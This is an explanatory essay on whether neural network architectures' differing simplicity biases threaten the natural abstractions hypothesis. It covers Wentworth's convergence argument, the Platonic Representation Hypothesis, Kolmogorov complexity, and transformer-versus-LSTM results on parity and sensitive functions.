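# Do Architecture-Specific Simplicity Biases Undermine the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis?

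## The hypothesis and the challenge from architecture

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the conjecture that very different kinds of minds, if they inhabit the same world, will come to think about it using roughly the same concepts. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), proposed the hypothesis and gave it its usual form in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

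One doubt about the hypothesis comes from differences in neural network architecture. A network's architecture is its fixed wiring plan, as distinct from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Different architectures make different things easy to learn, so networks might divide up the world differently, and some might do so in ways that no human would recognise.

### Three claims in one

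Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. The second, human-compatibility, is that these small summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

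Temperature is the standard example. Wentworth models a gas as a box of perfectly elastic balls. Each collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds, so the observer can soon predict only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. For an ideal gas, these quantities determine the temperature and pressure. A mind predicting the gas from outside has little other information it can use, whatever the mind is made of.

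"Tree" is a harder case, since no law of physics conserves trees. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth imagines that the earth is gone and a single tree remains. Much of the tree's genetic sequence would then carry no information about anything far away. On a planet full of genetically similar trees, the shared sequence carries information about trees that nobody has looked at yet, so a summary of it is worth having. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, an early survey, lists trees among the concepts that neural networks seem to form, sometimes in a single neuron. A commenter on the original essay thought "justice" was much less likely to be a natural abstraction, because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

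Architecture threatens the third claim. How much information escapes from a box of gas is a fact about the gas, and which words people use is a fact about people. Only convergence is a claim about learners in general, so only convergence can fail because learners differ in their construction. (A doubter could turn the point on humans too, whose brains are one more architecture.)

The hypothesis covers a "wide variety" of architectures. Wentworth's working definition of that class was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", according to *Natural Abstractions*, a long 2023 review of the research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence. This includes brains shaped by evolution and networks trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in whatever direction reduces error. *Natural Abstractions* adds that it is not yet clear exactly which systems belong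 to the class. This vagueness matters because it would let a defender of the hypothesis exclude any architecture that turned out to have strange concepts.

The same review divides convergence into several claims, and architecture could undermine each to a different degree. One claim is that most minds draw on a single small stock of abstractions, though each may use only some of them. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but they would learn it from a few examples if it ever fell. Similarly, if a network used an unfamiliar selection from the common stock, people could learn its concepts. Another claim is that the stock is roughly discrete. A system could logically track a weighted mixture of a gear's rotation speed and temperature instead of the two separate quantities, and varying the weights would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. According to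 the hypothesis, minds do not do this. If some architecture made odd mixtures easy to track and the separate quantities hard, its concepts would be alien to us in a stronger sense than snow is to the islanders.

Convergence matters for AI safety because it is the main reason to expect AI systems to contain human concepts. Anyone who wants to check what a system is pursuing, or to aim it at something people value, has to find those concepts inside it, a task known as ontology identification.

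### How four kinds of network process an input

A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image, applying the same weights at every position. Each output of a layer depends only on a small patch of that layer's input, and later layers combine the results over wider areas. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, identify the assumptions behind this design as locality, meaning that neighbouring pixels belong together, and translation invariance, meaning that a pattern counts as the same wherever it appears.

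A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it applies the same function to the current item and a hidden state, which is a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. The matching assumption is that the rules do not change over time.

A transformer, the industry's standard design for language models, stores a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every item in the text so far. For each new item it computes a query $q_t$, scores the query against every stored key, and outputs a weighted average of the stored values, $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$, with weights $a_{ti}$ proportional to $\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys. This operation, called attention, needs memory that grows with the length of the text.

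A state-space model such as Mamba goes back to keeping a running summary of fixed size. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) gives the model's recurrence as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with output $o_t = C_t^\top h_t$. Here $A_t$ controls what the state retains, $B_t$ controls what the new item adds to it, and $C_t$ controls what the network reads out. In Mamba all three operations can vary with the current item, so training can shape which items the summary keeps. *Mambalaya* (2026) contrasts this "compressed summary" with the transformer's uncompressed record.

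A network with a small fixed memory might be under more pressure to form abstractions than one that can look everything up, since an abstraction is a compressed summary, but this is only a guess. Architecture does affect what networks can readily do, though. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that earlier state-space models struggled even with parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. This task requires only a single bit of memory, flipped each time a one appears.

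The same paper also gives reason to treat the differences among the four designs as a matter of degree. Developers now combine Mamba-2 layers with attention in large hybrid models, and Mamba-2's recurrence can be rewritten as a form of masked attention.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a network trains on a thousand labelled photographs of apples and pears, in which every apple is red and round and every pear is green and tapered. The rules "red things are apples" and "round things are apples" both fit all the photographs. They give different answers for a green apple, and the photographs provide no basis for choosing between them.

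Battaglia and colleagues define an inductive bias as what allows a learning algorithm to prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. It can come from the architecture, a penalty the designer adds during training, or the starting assumptions of a statistical model. Every learner needs one. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) built a network with no built-in bias towards smooth or jagged functions. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although it could be trained normally, the researchers judged it practically useless.

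A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some measure. "Simple" can mean that the output changes slowly as the input changes, or that a program can compress the table of inputs and outputs to a small size. Neither measure has much to do with what a person would find simple. In the fruit example, a network may well learn the colour rule, because it can read colour off single pixels, while detecting roundness requires comparing many of them. A network whose first layers already traced outlines might learn the roundness rule instead.

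*Neural Redshift* also contains evidence that the simplicity bias comes from a network's components. It measured the complexity of the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights. Networks built with ReLU (a component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero) almost always computed simple functions. With other components in place of ReLU, such as a sine wave, complexity rose steeply with the network's depth and the size of its weights.

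### The challenge, step by step

The worry is about as old as the hypothesis. In the discussion under the 2021 essay, the commenter John Maxwell urged Wentworth to think about the inductive biases of the learning algorithm, and predicted that a theorem about convergence might have to include them among its conditions. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The training data fit more than one rule.
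2. Training tends to end at the rule that is simplest for the network in question.
3. Which rule is simplest depends on the architecture.
4. So two architectures, given the same data, may end at different rules.
5. Different rules use different concepts, so a network may come to use concepts that other networks, and people, lack.

The premise that the data leave a choice between concepts is fragile. If the photographs included a few green apples, the colour rule would no longer fit them. A defender of the hypothesis can argue that modern systems train on text and images so varied that they rule out nearly all the rivals to any concept that matters. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the size of the dataset alone doesn't settle it, since a million more red apples would still fit the colour rule.

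Training is not guaranteed to end at the simplest rule. Random weights in a ReLU network almost never produce a complex function, but Teney, Hartmann and colleagues point out that gradient descent can still find one. This kind of bias favors simpler functions among those that fit the data equally well, but it does not prevent a network from learning a complex function when the data require it.

There is better evidence that simplicity varies with architecture. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that trained transformers had learned functions of lower sensitivity than trained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. A low-sensitivity function is, roughly, one whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips. But these were functions of a few bits, which are much simpler than a concept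 like "tree". The architectures in wide use may also differ from each other less than architectures in general could. Many of them share ReLU-like components, layer normalization and residual connections, all of which *Neural Redshift* found to push towards low complexity. This similarity makes today's networks more likely to agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence for the hypothesis, which covers a wide variety of minds, not just the few designs that engineers kept because they work.

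The inference from different rules to different concepts looks like the weakest step in the argument. Two networks might share the concepts of colour and shape, and differ only in which one they use to choose a label. Networks may also give identical answers but compute them through different internal variables, and the hypothesis is about those variables. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether two networks share concepts, so researchers have developed measures that compare their internal activations directly.

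### Three questions that often run together

People draw at least three conclusions from findings that two networks use the same concepts, and each conclusion needs separate support.

The narrowest claim is that AI systems converge with one another. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies, mostly of computer vision, found that internal representations were more similar among more powerful models than among weaker ones. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that researchers there have since re-examined the claim that this trend points to one shared picture of the world and found the situation more complex. They first questioned what the similarity scores meant.

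AI systems could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from humans. The *Implications and Evidence* survey cites a finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied more on texture to classify objects, whereas people find shape more natural.

The shared concepts might come from the world, as temperature seems to be a property of the gas, or from the learners, which resemble one another and train on similar material. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critique of several convergence hypotheses, argues for the second explanation. It claims that current systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. Experiments that change only the architecture cannot refute this. If the concepts survive the change, the architecture was not responsible for them, but the shared training data still could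 be.

There are three positions on the challenge from architecture. The first is that data and capability override architecture. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2024) claims that, given the same dataset and long enough training, pretty much every sufficiently large model converges to the same point. The second is that architecture determines what is simple for a network, and therefore which concepts it forms, so some differences will persist at any scale. The third is that convergence is real but conditional. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay that defends this view, predicts that similar learners in similar environments will arrive at similar abstractions, but that some of those abstractions will diverge when the architecture or the training pressure changes.

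## The case that data and capability override architecture

Wentworth's main argument for convergence does not depend on a system's architecture. He gave it in the discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities among the systems themselves. Wentworth accepts that a powerful enough computer could predict how a gas behaves without any concept of temperature, by tracking every molecule. But he argues that a highly capable system could avoid the natural abstractions only with exponentially large amounts of computation (such as a full quantum-level simulation), enormous amounts of training data, or both. He therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use the natural abstractions in practice.

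### Cheap and correct reasoning

Differences between architectures look small beside an exponential increase in difficulty. A table with one row for every possible state of 300 on/off switches would need $2^{300}$ rows, roughly $10^{90}$, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of switches that are on takes only 301 values. If that number is all anyone needs for prediction, learning it would be far easier than filling in the table, even with an architecture that made it a hundred times harder to learn than another would.

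Wentworth corrected another participant in the discussion who thought he was ranking abstractions by how much computation they require. A system can reason correctly at the lower level, without a given abstraction, but this takes a great deal of computation. If it uses an abstraction that does not match the world, its predictions will be wrong. "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions," he wrote. On this account, the rule "red things are apples" takes little computation but is wrong, and training on green apples would correct it. Wentworth allows for some variation, since a system may use only some natural abstractions or be wrong about only some things.

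Wentworth expects reasoning to be correct and use few resources because of selection. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that one would expect selection pressure, in evolution or training, to favour the efficient use of resources. He sees abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world, and he wants to establish that selection shapes a system's internal organisation to reflect that structure.

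The same interview contains a warning about this kind of inference. According to results called coherence theorems, a system that nobody can drain of money through trades must act as if it maximised the expected value of some fixed utility function. Wentworth points out that financial markets have no such function, even though they are extremely hard to exploit. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which traders grew richer in the meantime. The theorems assume that this history makes no difference. Two equally efficient networks might likewise differ internally because they learned things in a different order, and the efficiency argument does not rule this out.

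### One set of concepts, used in part

The argument compares natural abstractions with brute force and with error, but not with other efficient, correct summaries of the same system. If there were many of these, a network's architecture could still determine which one it learned. Wentworth replies that there are few. He holds that any given environment has a single discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a fully general and capable system must be able to use nearly all of them, learning some only when it needs them. Weaker systems use a selection from this set, and their selections are more alike when they have similar senses and goals. Even very different weak systems should still draw on the same set, rather than on continuous mixtures of, for example, a gear's speed and temperature.

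Capability could override architecture if weak systems differ because each lacks some of the concepts, and they fill the gaps as they improve. Wentworth gives the example that people cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter adds that people who are both deaf and blind can handle the same abstractions as everyone else, and that Helen Keller learned to speak without hearing. Both examples change the senses and leave the brain much as it was, so they are better evidence that concepts survive a change of data than a change of architecture.

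The way people learn words is some evidence that concepts are discrete. In the comments on his 2021 essay, Wentworth observed that one person can work out what another means by a word without an astronomical number of examples. That would be impossible if the candidate meanings lay arbitrarily close together. He is right, but a shared human inductive bias could narrow the candidates just as well as discrete concepts in the world could. Separating the two explanations requires learners that do not share the human bias.

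### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who study the insides of vision networks, proposed something similar a year before Wentworth's essay. *Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks, the last of which it calls universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to an identifiable property of the input, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

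Their examples were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, which helps a network locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers saw both in several vision architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

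Olah and colleagues called their three claims deliberately speculative and their evidence for universality anecdotal, since it covered only a couple of low-level features. They could not tell whether these features were typical. All the networks were convolutional, so the comparison covered only one family of architectures. They also pointed out a problem that applies to later work, which is that a high correlation between two features does not make them the same concept. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

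A network may keep concepts discrete even when individual neurons respond to a mixture of them. *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also describes a clean car detector elsewhere in the network, whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The paper suggests that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear together.

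### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) is the most influential recent version of the case. It argues that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on the wall of their cave, with networks as the prisoners and data as the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language models and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world."

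The paper compares networks by how they relate inputs to one another. A network encodes an input $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$, and its kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, is in effect a table of how similarly it encodes each pair of inputs. Two networks have similar representations when their tables are similar, even if no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect such similarity.

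The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few. Let $S_i$ be the set of representations good enough for task $i$. A network trained on $N$ tasks needs a member of $S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N$, and a further task can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A network that only has to name fruit can rely on colour. If it must also predict whether the fruit will roll off a table, it needs to represent shape, whatever its architecture. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" treats text prediction as a large and varied bundle of tasks, and so predicts that language models are especially constrained. Still, many representations can remain after the set shrinks, and a new task removes none of them if it needs only the distinctions that earlier tasks required.

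According to the capacity hypothesis, if one representation is best for the usual training objectives, larger models, "even of different architectures," should tend towards it. A small network may be unable to compute that representation and will instead learn an approximation that varies with its design. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to compute the best one. This is a good reason to expect some differences between small networks to fade with scale. But it assumes a single optimum, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the "Platonic object" of convergence is.

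Huh and colleagues recognise that capacity alone cannot explain convergence, because a larger model has more ways to fit the same data and could learn a needlessly strange one. They propose the simplicity bias hypothesis, that deep networks tend towards simple fits and that this tendency strengthens as the networks grow.

### The assumption about simplicity

This answer assumes that the same solutions are simple for different architectures. Write $C_A(f)$ and $C_B(f)$ for the complexity of a solution $f$ as measured for architectures $A$ and $B$. Among the solutions that fit the data, $A$'s bias favours the one with the lowest $C_A$, and $B$'s bias favours the one with the lowest $C_B$. A stronger bias pushes the networks towards the same solution if the two measures rank the solutions alike, but towards different solutions if one measure ranks the colour rule first and the other ranks the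 roundness rule first.

The challenge from architecture begins with the claim that architectures have different standards of simplicity, so a defender of the hypothesis cannot answer it by appealing to simplicity bias in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues' result on transformers and LSTMs suggests that these standards do differ at least a little, for functions of a few bits. Huh and colleagues write of deep networks as one class, and the simplicity bias they describe may well be common to all of them, but architectures could share that bias and still favor different solutions.

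Defenders of the hypothesis might draw a limited analogy with algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed constant, since one can always write a translator. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for a sufficiently complex object, and perhaps the choice of architecture hardly matters in a sufficiently rich world. But the constant may be large compared with the difference in complexity between two rival concepts, and a network of fixed size cannot run every program.

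There is a part of the Platonic case that does not need shared simplicity at all. Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that sees pairs of observations and must judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training is at its optimum when

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

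where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. If each turns up in 1% of time windows and both turn up in 0.5%, they coincide fifty times more often than chance would predict, and the logarithm is about 3.9. If they are unrelated, it is zero. No term in the equation refers to the architecture. If pictures and sentences both record the same events without loss, the probabilities are the same for both, and so a vision network and a language network should arrive at the same kernel.

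The paper illustrates this with colour. Distances between colour words in a language model resemble the distances people perceive between the colours, and the way colours occur together in photographs yields roughly the same layout.

The derivation is exact only when each event has one observation and each observation comes from one event. Real data lose information, and different kinds of data can lose different information. The paper concedes that words may fail to convey a total eclipse, and that no image could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." Its test of vision models against language models used Wikipedia pictures with their captions, which carry much the same content by design. But Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that most data contain something that does not carry over from one medium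 to another, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

Two networks with matching kernels may also represent concepts differently. Rotating all of a network's encodings together leaves every inner product unchanged, so a network with one neuron for a gear's speed and another for its temperature can have exactly the same kernel as a network whose two neurons track mixtures of them. This would be a mild kind of strangeness, because the separate quantities can still be recovered from the mixtures. But it means the Platonic hypothesis could be true even if discreteness is false.

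Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports recent support. Researchers took seven independently trained models of how atoms interact, each with its own internal coordinate system, and mapped them into a common space using a set of anchor points. The same periodic organisation of the chemical elements appeared in all seven, regardless of architecture or training data, as this view predicts. But physics imposes strong regularities in this field, much as it does on a gas, so the result is weaker evidence that models would share a concept like "tree," and weaker still for one like "justice."

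### What would count against the cost argument

Wentworth says a lack of convergence among systems with different selection pressures, constraints or goals is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He limits this test to systems that are under pressure to develop fairly general-purpose capabilities and actually achieve them. Huh and colleagues make a similar exception for special-purpose systems, which may do best with shortcuts detached from reality.

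The proviso that a system be "capable enough" is reasonable, since nobody expects a chess program to have a concept of snow. But Wentworth gives no threshold, so whenever two systems turn out to have different concepts, a defender can reply that one of them was not yet capable enough. Worse, he holds that full capability requires the use of nearly all the natural abstractions. If that were part of the definition of capability, a system with alien concepts would not count as fully capable however well it performed, and no observation could count against the hypothesis.

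Researchers should measure capability by the range of tasks a system performs and how well it performs them, without looking inside it. The claim about natural abstractions then becomes a prediction about what they will find when they do look inside. Two equally and broadly capable systems, with realistic limits on computation and data, should have largely the same concepts even if their architectures differ. If they do not, that weakens the argument that these limits push systems toward the same concepts, because at least one system has found another way to be efficient and correct. Testing the trend does not require a capability threshold. Differences due to architecture should shrink as capability rises, and if they level off well short of agreement, "not yet capable enough" becomes a harder explanation to believe with each stronger generation of models. The agreement Huh and colleagues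 measured rises with capability but reaches only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since re-examined the trend.

In the discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural*, one defender of the hypothesis lists the counting numbers, "bigger" and "smaller," and "empty" and "full," and thinks it silly to deny that any natural abstractions exist. The examples are persuasive, but they support only the claim that some exist. Someone who worries about architecture can accept them and still doubt that a network will share our concept of a tree, let alone of a person's interests. Another participant says that if different AI systems did not converge in how they represent reality, he would take that as evidence against the hypothesis or as disproof. He also thinks the hypothesis holds only under restricted assumptions, and that the open question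 is how restricted.

Quanta Magazine reports that Isola finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases where it may be absent, because he thinks science aims to find universals. This is a sensible way to choose what to study. But when weighing evidence about architecture, the possible exceptions should count for more, because a hypothesis about a wide variety of minds has to hold in the cases most likely to refute it.

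Counterexamples to Wentworth's prediction that concepts are discrete would be the hardest to explain away, because he applies it to weak systems as well as strong ones. If a small network of unusual design reliably tracked a weighted mixture of speed and temperature, and used neither quantity on its own, it would be evidence against this prediction whatever the network's capabilities. It would be difficult, though, to show that the mixture was a single concept rather than two ordinary concepts represented by the same neurons.

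## The case that architecture decides what is simple

The case that architecture decides what is simple starts from a theorem that makes simplicity relative to a programming language. The same theorem gives defenders of convergence some support, because it shows that changing the language alters an object's complexity by at most a constant.

### Simple in which language?

Let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ in a general-purpose language $U$. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the invariance theorem in the 1960s. For any other language $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

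$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

We can prove this by putting an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of the shortest $V$-program for $x$. The result is a $U$-program that prints $x$ and is longer than the $V$-program by the length of the interpreter. This length, $c$, depends on the two languages but not on $x$.

For a simple $x$ this constant can matter a lot, and the theorem puts no limit on its size. For any string, however intricate, one could design a language that describes it in a single bit. Suppose the rule "red things are apples" takes 20 bits in $U$ and 50 in $V$, while "round things are apples" takes 50 bits in $U$ and 20 in $V$. The theorem permits this reversal if the interpreters in each direction are at least 30 bits long, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. If a learner gives each rule a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, it will start out favouring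 colour by a factor of about a billion with $U$, and roundness by the same factor with $V$. Evidence on which the rules disagree can eventually outweigh any fixed prior, but even a thousand photographs that fit both rules would leave these odds unchanged.

An architecture determines which function each setting of its weights computes, much as a programming language determines what each program computes. Many settings may compute the same function, so let $P_A(f)$ be the share of architecture $A$'s weight settings that compute $f$. Then $-\log_2 P_A(f)$ acts as a description length for $f$. It is about 10 bits for a function that one in a thousand random settings computes, and about 30 bits for a function that one in a billion computes.

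Bhattamishra and colleagues treat this share as a prior probability. Conditioning on the training examples removes every function that gets any of them wrong and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. They cite evidence that, across a range of architectures and datasets, ordinary gradient training produces each function about as often as this calculation predicts.

The analogy is loose because gradient training does not draw weights at random and, more seriously, because a network of fixed size cannot run every interpreter. A transformer with 30 layers performs 30 rounds of computation however long its input is, whereas a recurrent network performs one round per item, so the transformer cannot simply imitate the recurrent network step by step. Without an interpreter, no theorem bounds the difference in complexity by a constant, and the difference may grow with the length of the input.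 The analogy therefore supports convergence less than it seems to.

### The parity of twenty bits

Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, suits a recurrent network. The network needs only one bit of state, and it can update that bit by the same rule at every position in a string of any length.

Parity looks very different to a network that takes in the whole string at once, and sensitivity is the usual way to measure the difference. For a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit string $x$, the sensitivity

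$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

counts the bits whose flipping changes the answer, where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. Averaging over all $2^n$ strings gives the average sensitivity. With 20 bits, a function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority, which asks whether ones outnumber zeros, comes to about 3.5, and a function with random answers to about 10. Parity has a sensitivity of 20 on every string, the highest value possible.

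Bhattamishra and colleagues found that when they drew weights uniformly from a wide range, transformers computed functions of far lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. With the starting weights developers use in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller. Both learned parity on strings of up to 20 bits, but on 40-bit strings transformers failed while LSTMs still learned it easily.

The researchers then made the answer depend on the parity of only four of the 40 bits, and the result reversed. Transformers learned the rule, while LSTMs fitted their training strings perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. The paper tentatively attributes this to LSTMs resembling a machine that reads bit by bit and transformers resembling a kind of circuit. The machine needs only two states for full parity but more for the four-bit version, because it has to keep track of which bits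 count. For the circuit, the four-bit version is easier. This is the closest result in the literature to the reversal in the fruit example, because the rule that is simple for one architecture is hard for the other.

The paper also reports two results that do not fit the pattern. Transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs when judging whether film reviews were favourable, on either of two collections of reviews. The two architectures also did about equally well on versions of the sparse tasks in which the strings varied in length.

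### Why transformers find parity hard

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to attention. Attention computes a weighted average, and changing one of $n$ items typically moves the average by about $1/n$. The network has to amplify this small change to reverse its answer. Layer normalization can do this because it divides activations by their spread, which magnifies them when the spread is close to zero. But the weights must be almost exactly right for the spread to be that small.

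Hahn and Rofin proved a lower bound on how fragile such a solution is. If a wide transformer computes $f$ with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, and its weights are changed by a tiny random amount, then on long inputs the mean squared change in its output is at least roughly the average sensitivity of $f$ divided by $n$. For parity this ratio is 1 at every length, so even a tiny error in the weights ruins the answers once the strings are long enough. For majority the average sensitivity grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and the bound no longer implies fragility. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, fragility rose steadily with length for parity and barely rose for majority.

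The difficulty goes away if the transformer writes down its intermediate results. When Hahn and Rofin trained one to output the running parity after each bit, each step depended only on the current bit and the previous answer, and fragility stayed low at lengths of about 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the analysis to other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, such as multiplication and finding a median. The written steps in effect give the transformer a running state like a recurrent network's. What is simple for an architecture therefore depends partly on how people run it, and language models that reason at length before they answer are less limited by what a single pass can compute.

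Work from 2026 has separated what transformers can represent from what they are likely to learn. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no single-layer transformer can compute parity at all lengths, and constructs a four-layer one that does. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has some long strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. Flipping a bit always changes parity, so the weight settings that compute parity at every length have zero volume, and parity's description length, in the sense above, is infinite.

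The same theorem also covers the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer, yet Kövér and colleagues confirm that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. They also show that if layer normalization includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero, no transformer can compute any non-constant yes-or-no function with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths. Theorems about unlimited length exclude so much that we cannot tell from them alone which functions of 20 bits will be hard for a transformer. The failures at 40 bits are better evidence of that.

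Different architectures may also reach the same answers in different ways. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which a transformer learned parity by a shortcut, memorising the odd-even pattern in its feed-forward layers. Such a network presumably holds something like a count of the ones and looks up whether that count is odd, whereas a recurrent network can hold a single bit that flips each time it reads a one. Both could be correct on every 20-bit string while tracking different quantities.

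This may carry over to a concept like "tree" less than the theorems suggest. The temperature of a gas hardly changes when one molecule speeds up, and a tree that loses a leaf is still a tree. The summaries Wentworth has in mind are what remains when most details make no difference, so they should have low sensitivity almost by definition, and a bias against sensitive functions may push networks towards natural abstractions. Parity, where every detail matters, is about as far from a natural abstraction as a function can get. The four-bit task is harder for a defender of the hypothesis to dismiss, because LSTMs failed to learn it even though its sensitivity is only 4 out of a possible 40.

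### Cameras, scoring rules and electrons

*Abstractions are not Natural*, the post that prompted Wentworth's argument about cost, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of neural networks. It attributes convergence to similarities among minds, and argues for this by removing those similarities one at a time.

If two otherwise identical systems have the same world and the same goals, but one sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, the first may form a concept of blue that the second lacks. According to the post, nobody would count this against the hypothesis, because everyone would attribute the difference to the camera. Likewise, everyone would attribute a tarantula's failure to acquire the concept of Bulgaria from lectures on Bulgarian history to its brain.

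The next example holds the senses and the brain fixed and changes only the goal, or utility function. Two programs can turn the pixels of a six-by-six grid black or white. Program A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Program B earns points for white pixels around the outer rim and black ones in the middle square. Both programs must be short, so neither can list an instruction for every pixel. A would presumably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "middle". By this point the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, and the post warns that this is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

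One commenter replied by putting both programs on the same board. A then has to predict what B will do, which requires the concepts of rim and middle. The reply is somewhat persuasive for AI systems that learn from human text, since they have to predict people. But it works only if A is capable enough and has a reason to model B. The post makes a related point about honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find food. Humans learned what the dances mean only because some people wanted to know and spent years studying them.

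The camera changes the data and the scoring rule changes the objective, so neither of the main examples is really about architecture. Wentworth can also accept both, since he expects limited systems to use different selections from a common stock of concepts. The grid does challenge the idea that this stock is small. It contains $2^{36}$ possible sets of pixels, about 69 billion, and for each set somebody could write a scoring rule that makes a concept of it useful. A defender has to add that the goals minds actually have are much less arbitrary than such rules, which is plausible but is a claim about minds as well as about the world.

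Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, is the best-known proponent of the view that AIs think in alien concepts. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought this very likely true even of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. His later comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post about his disagreement with Wentworth, is more qualified. In it, he expects an AI's concepts to line up noticeably with ours where they help predict the natural world, and writes that "it wouldn't surprise me to find distinct thoughts in there about electrons."

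He expects much larger differences in reflective concepts, which partly describe the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, so an AI that has nothing like effort may lack the concept entirely, rather than just draw its boundary differently.

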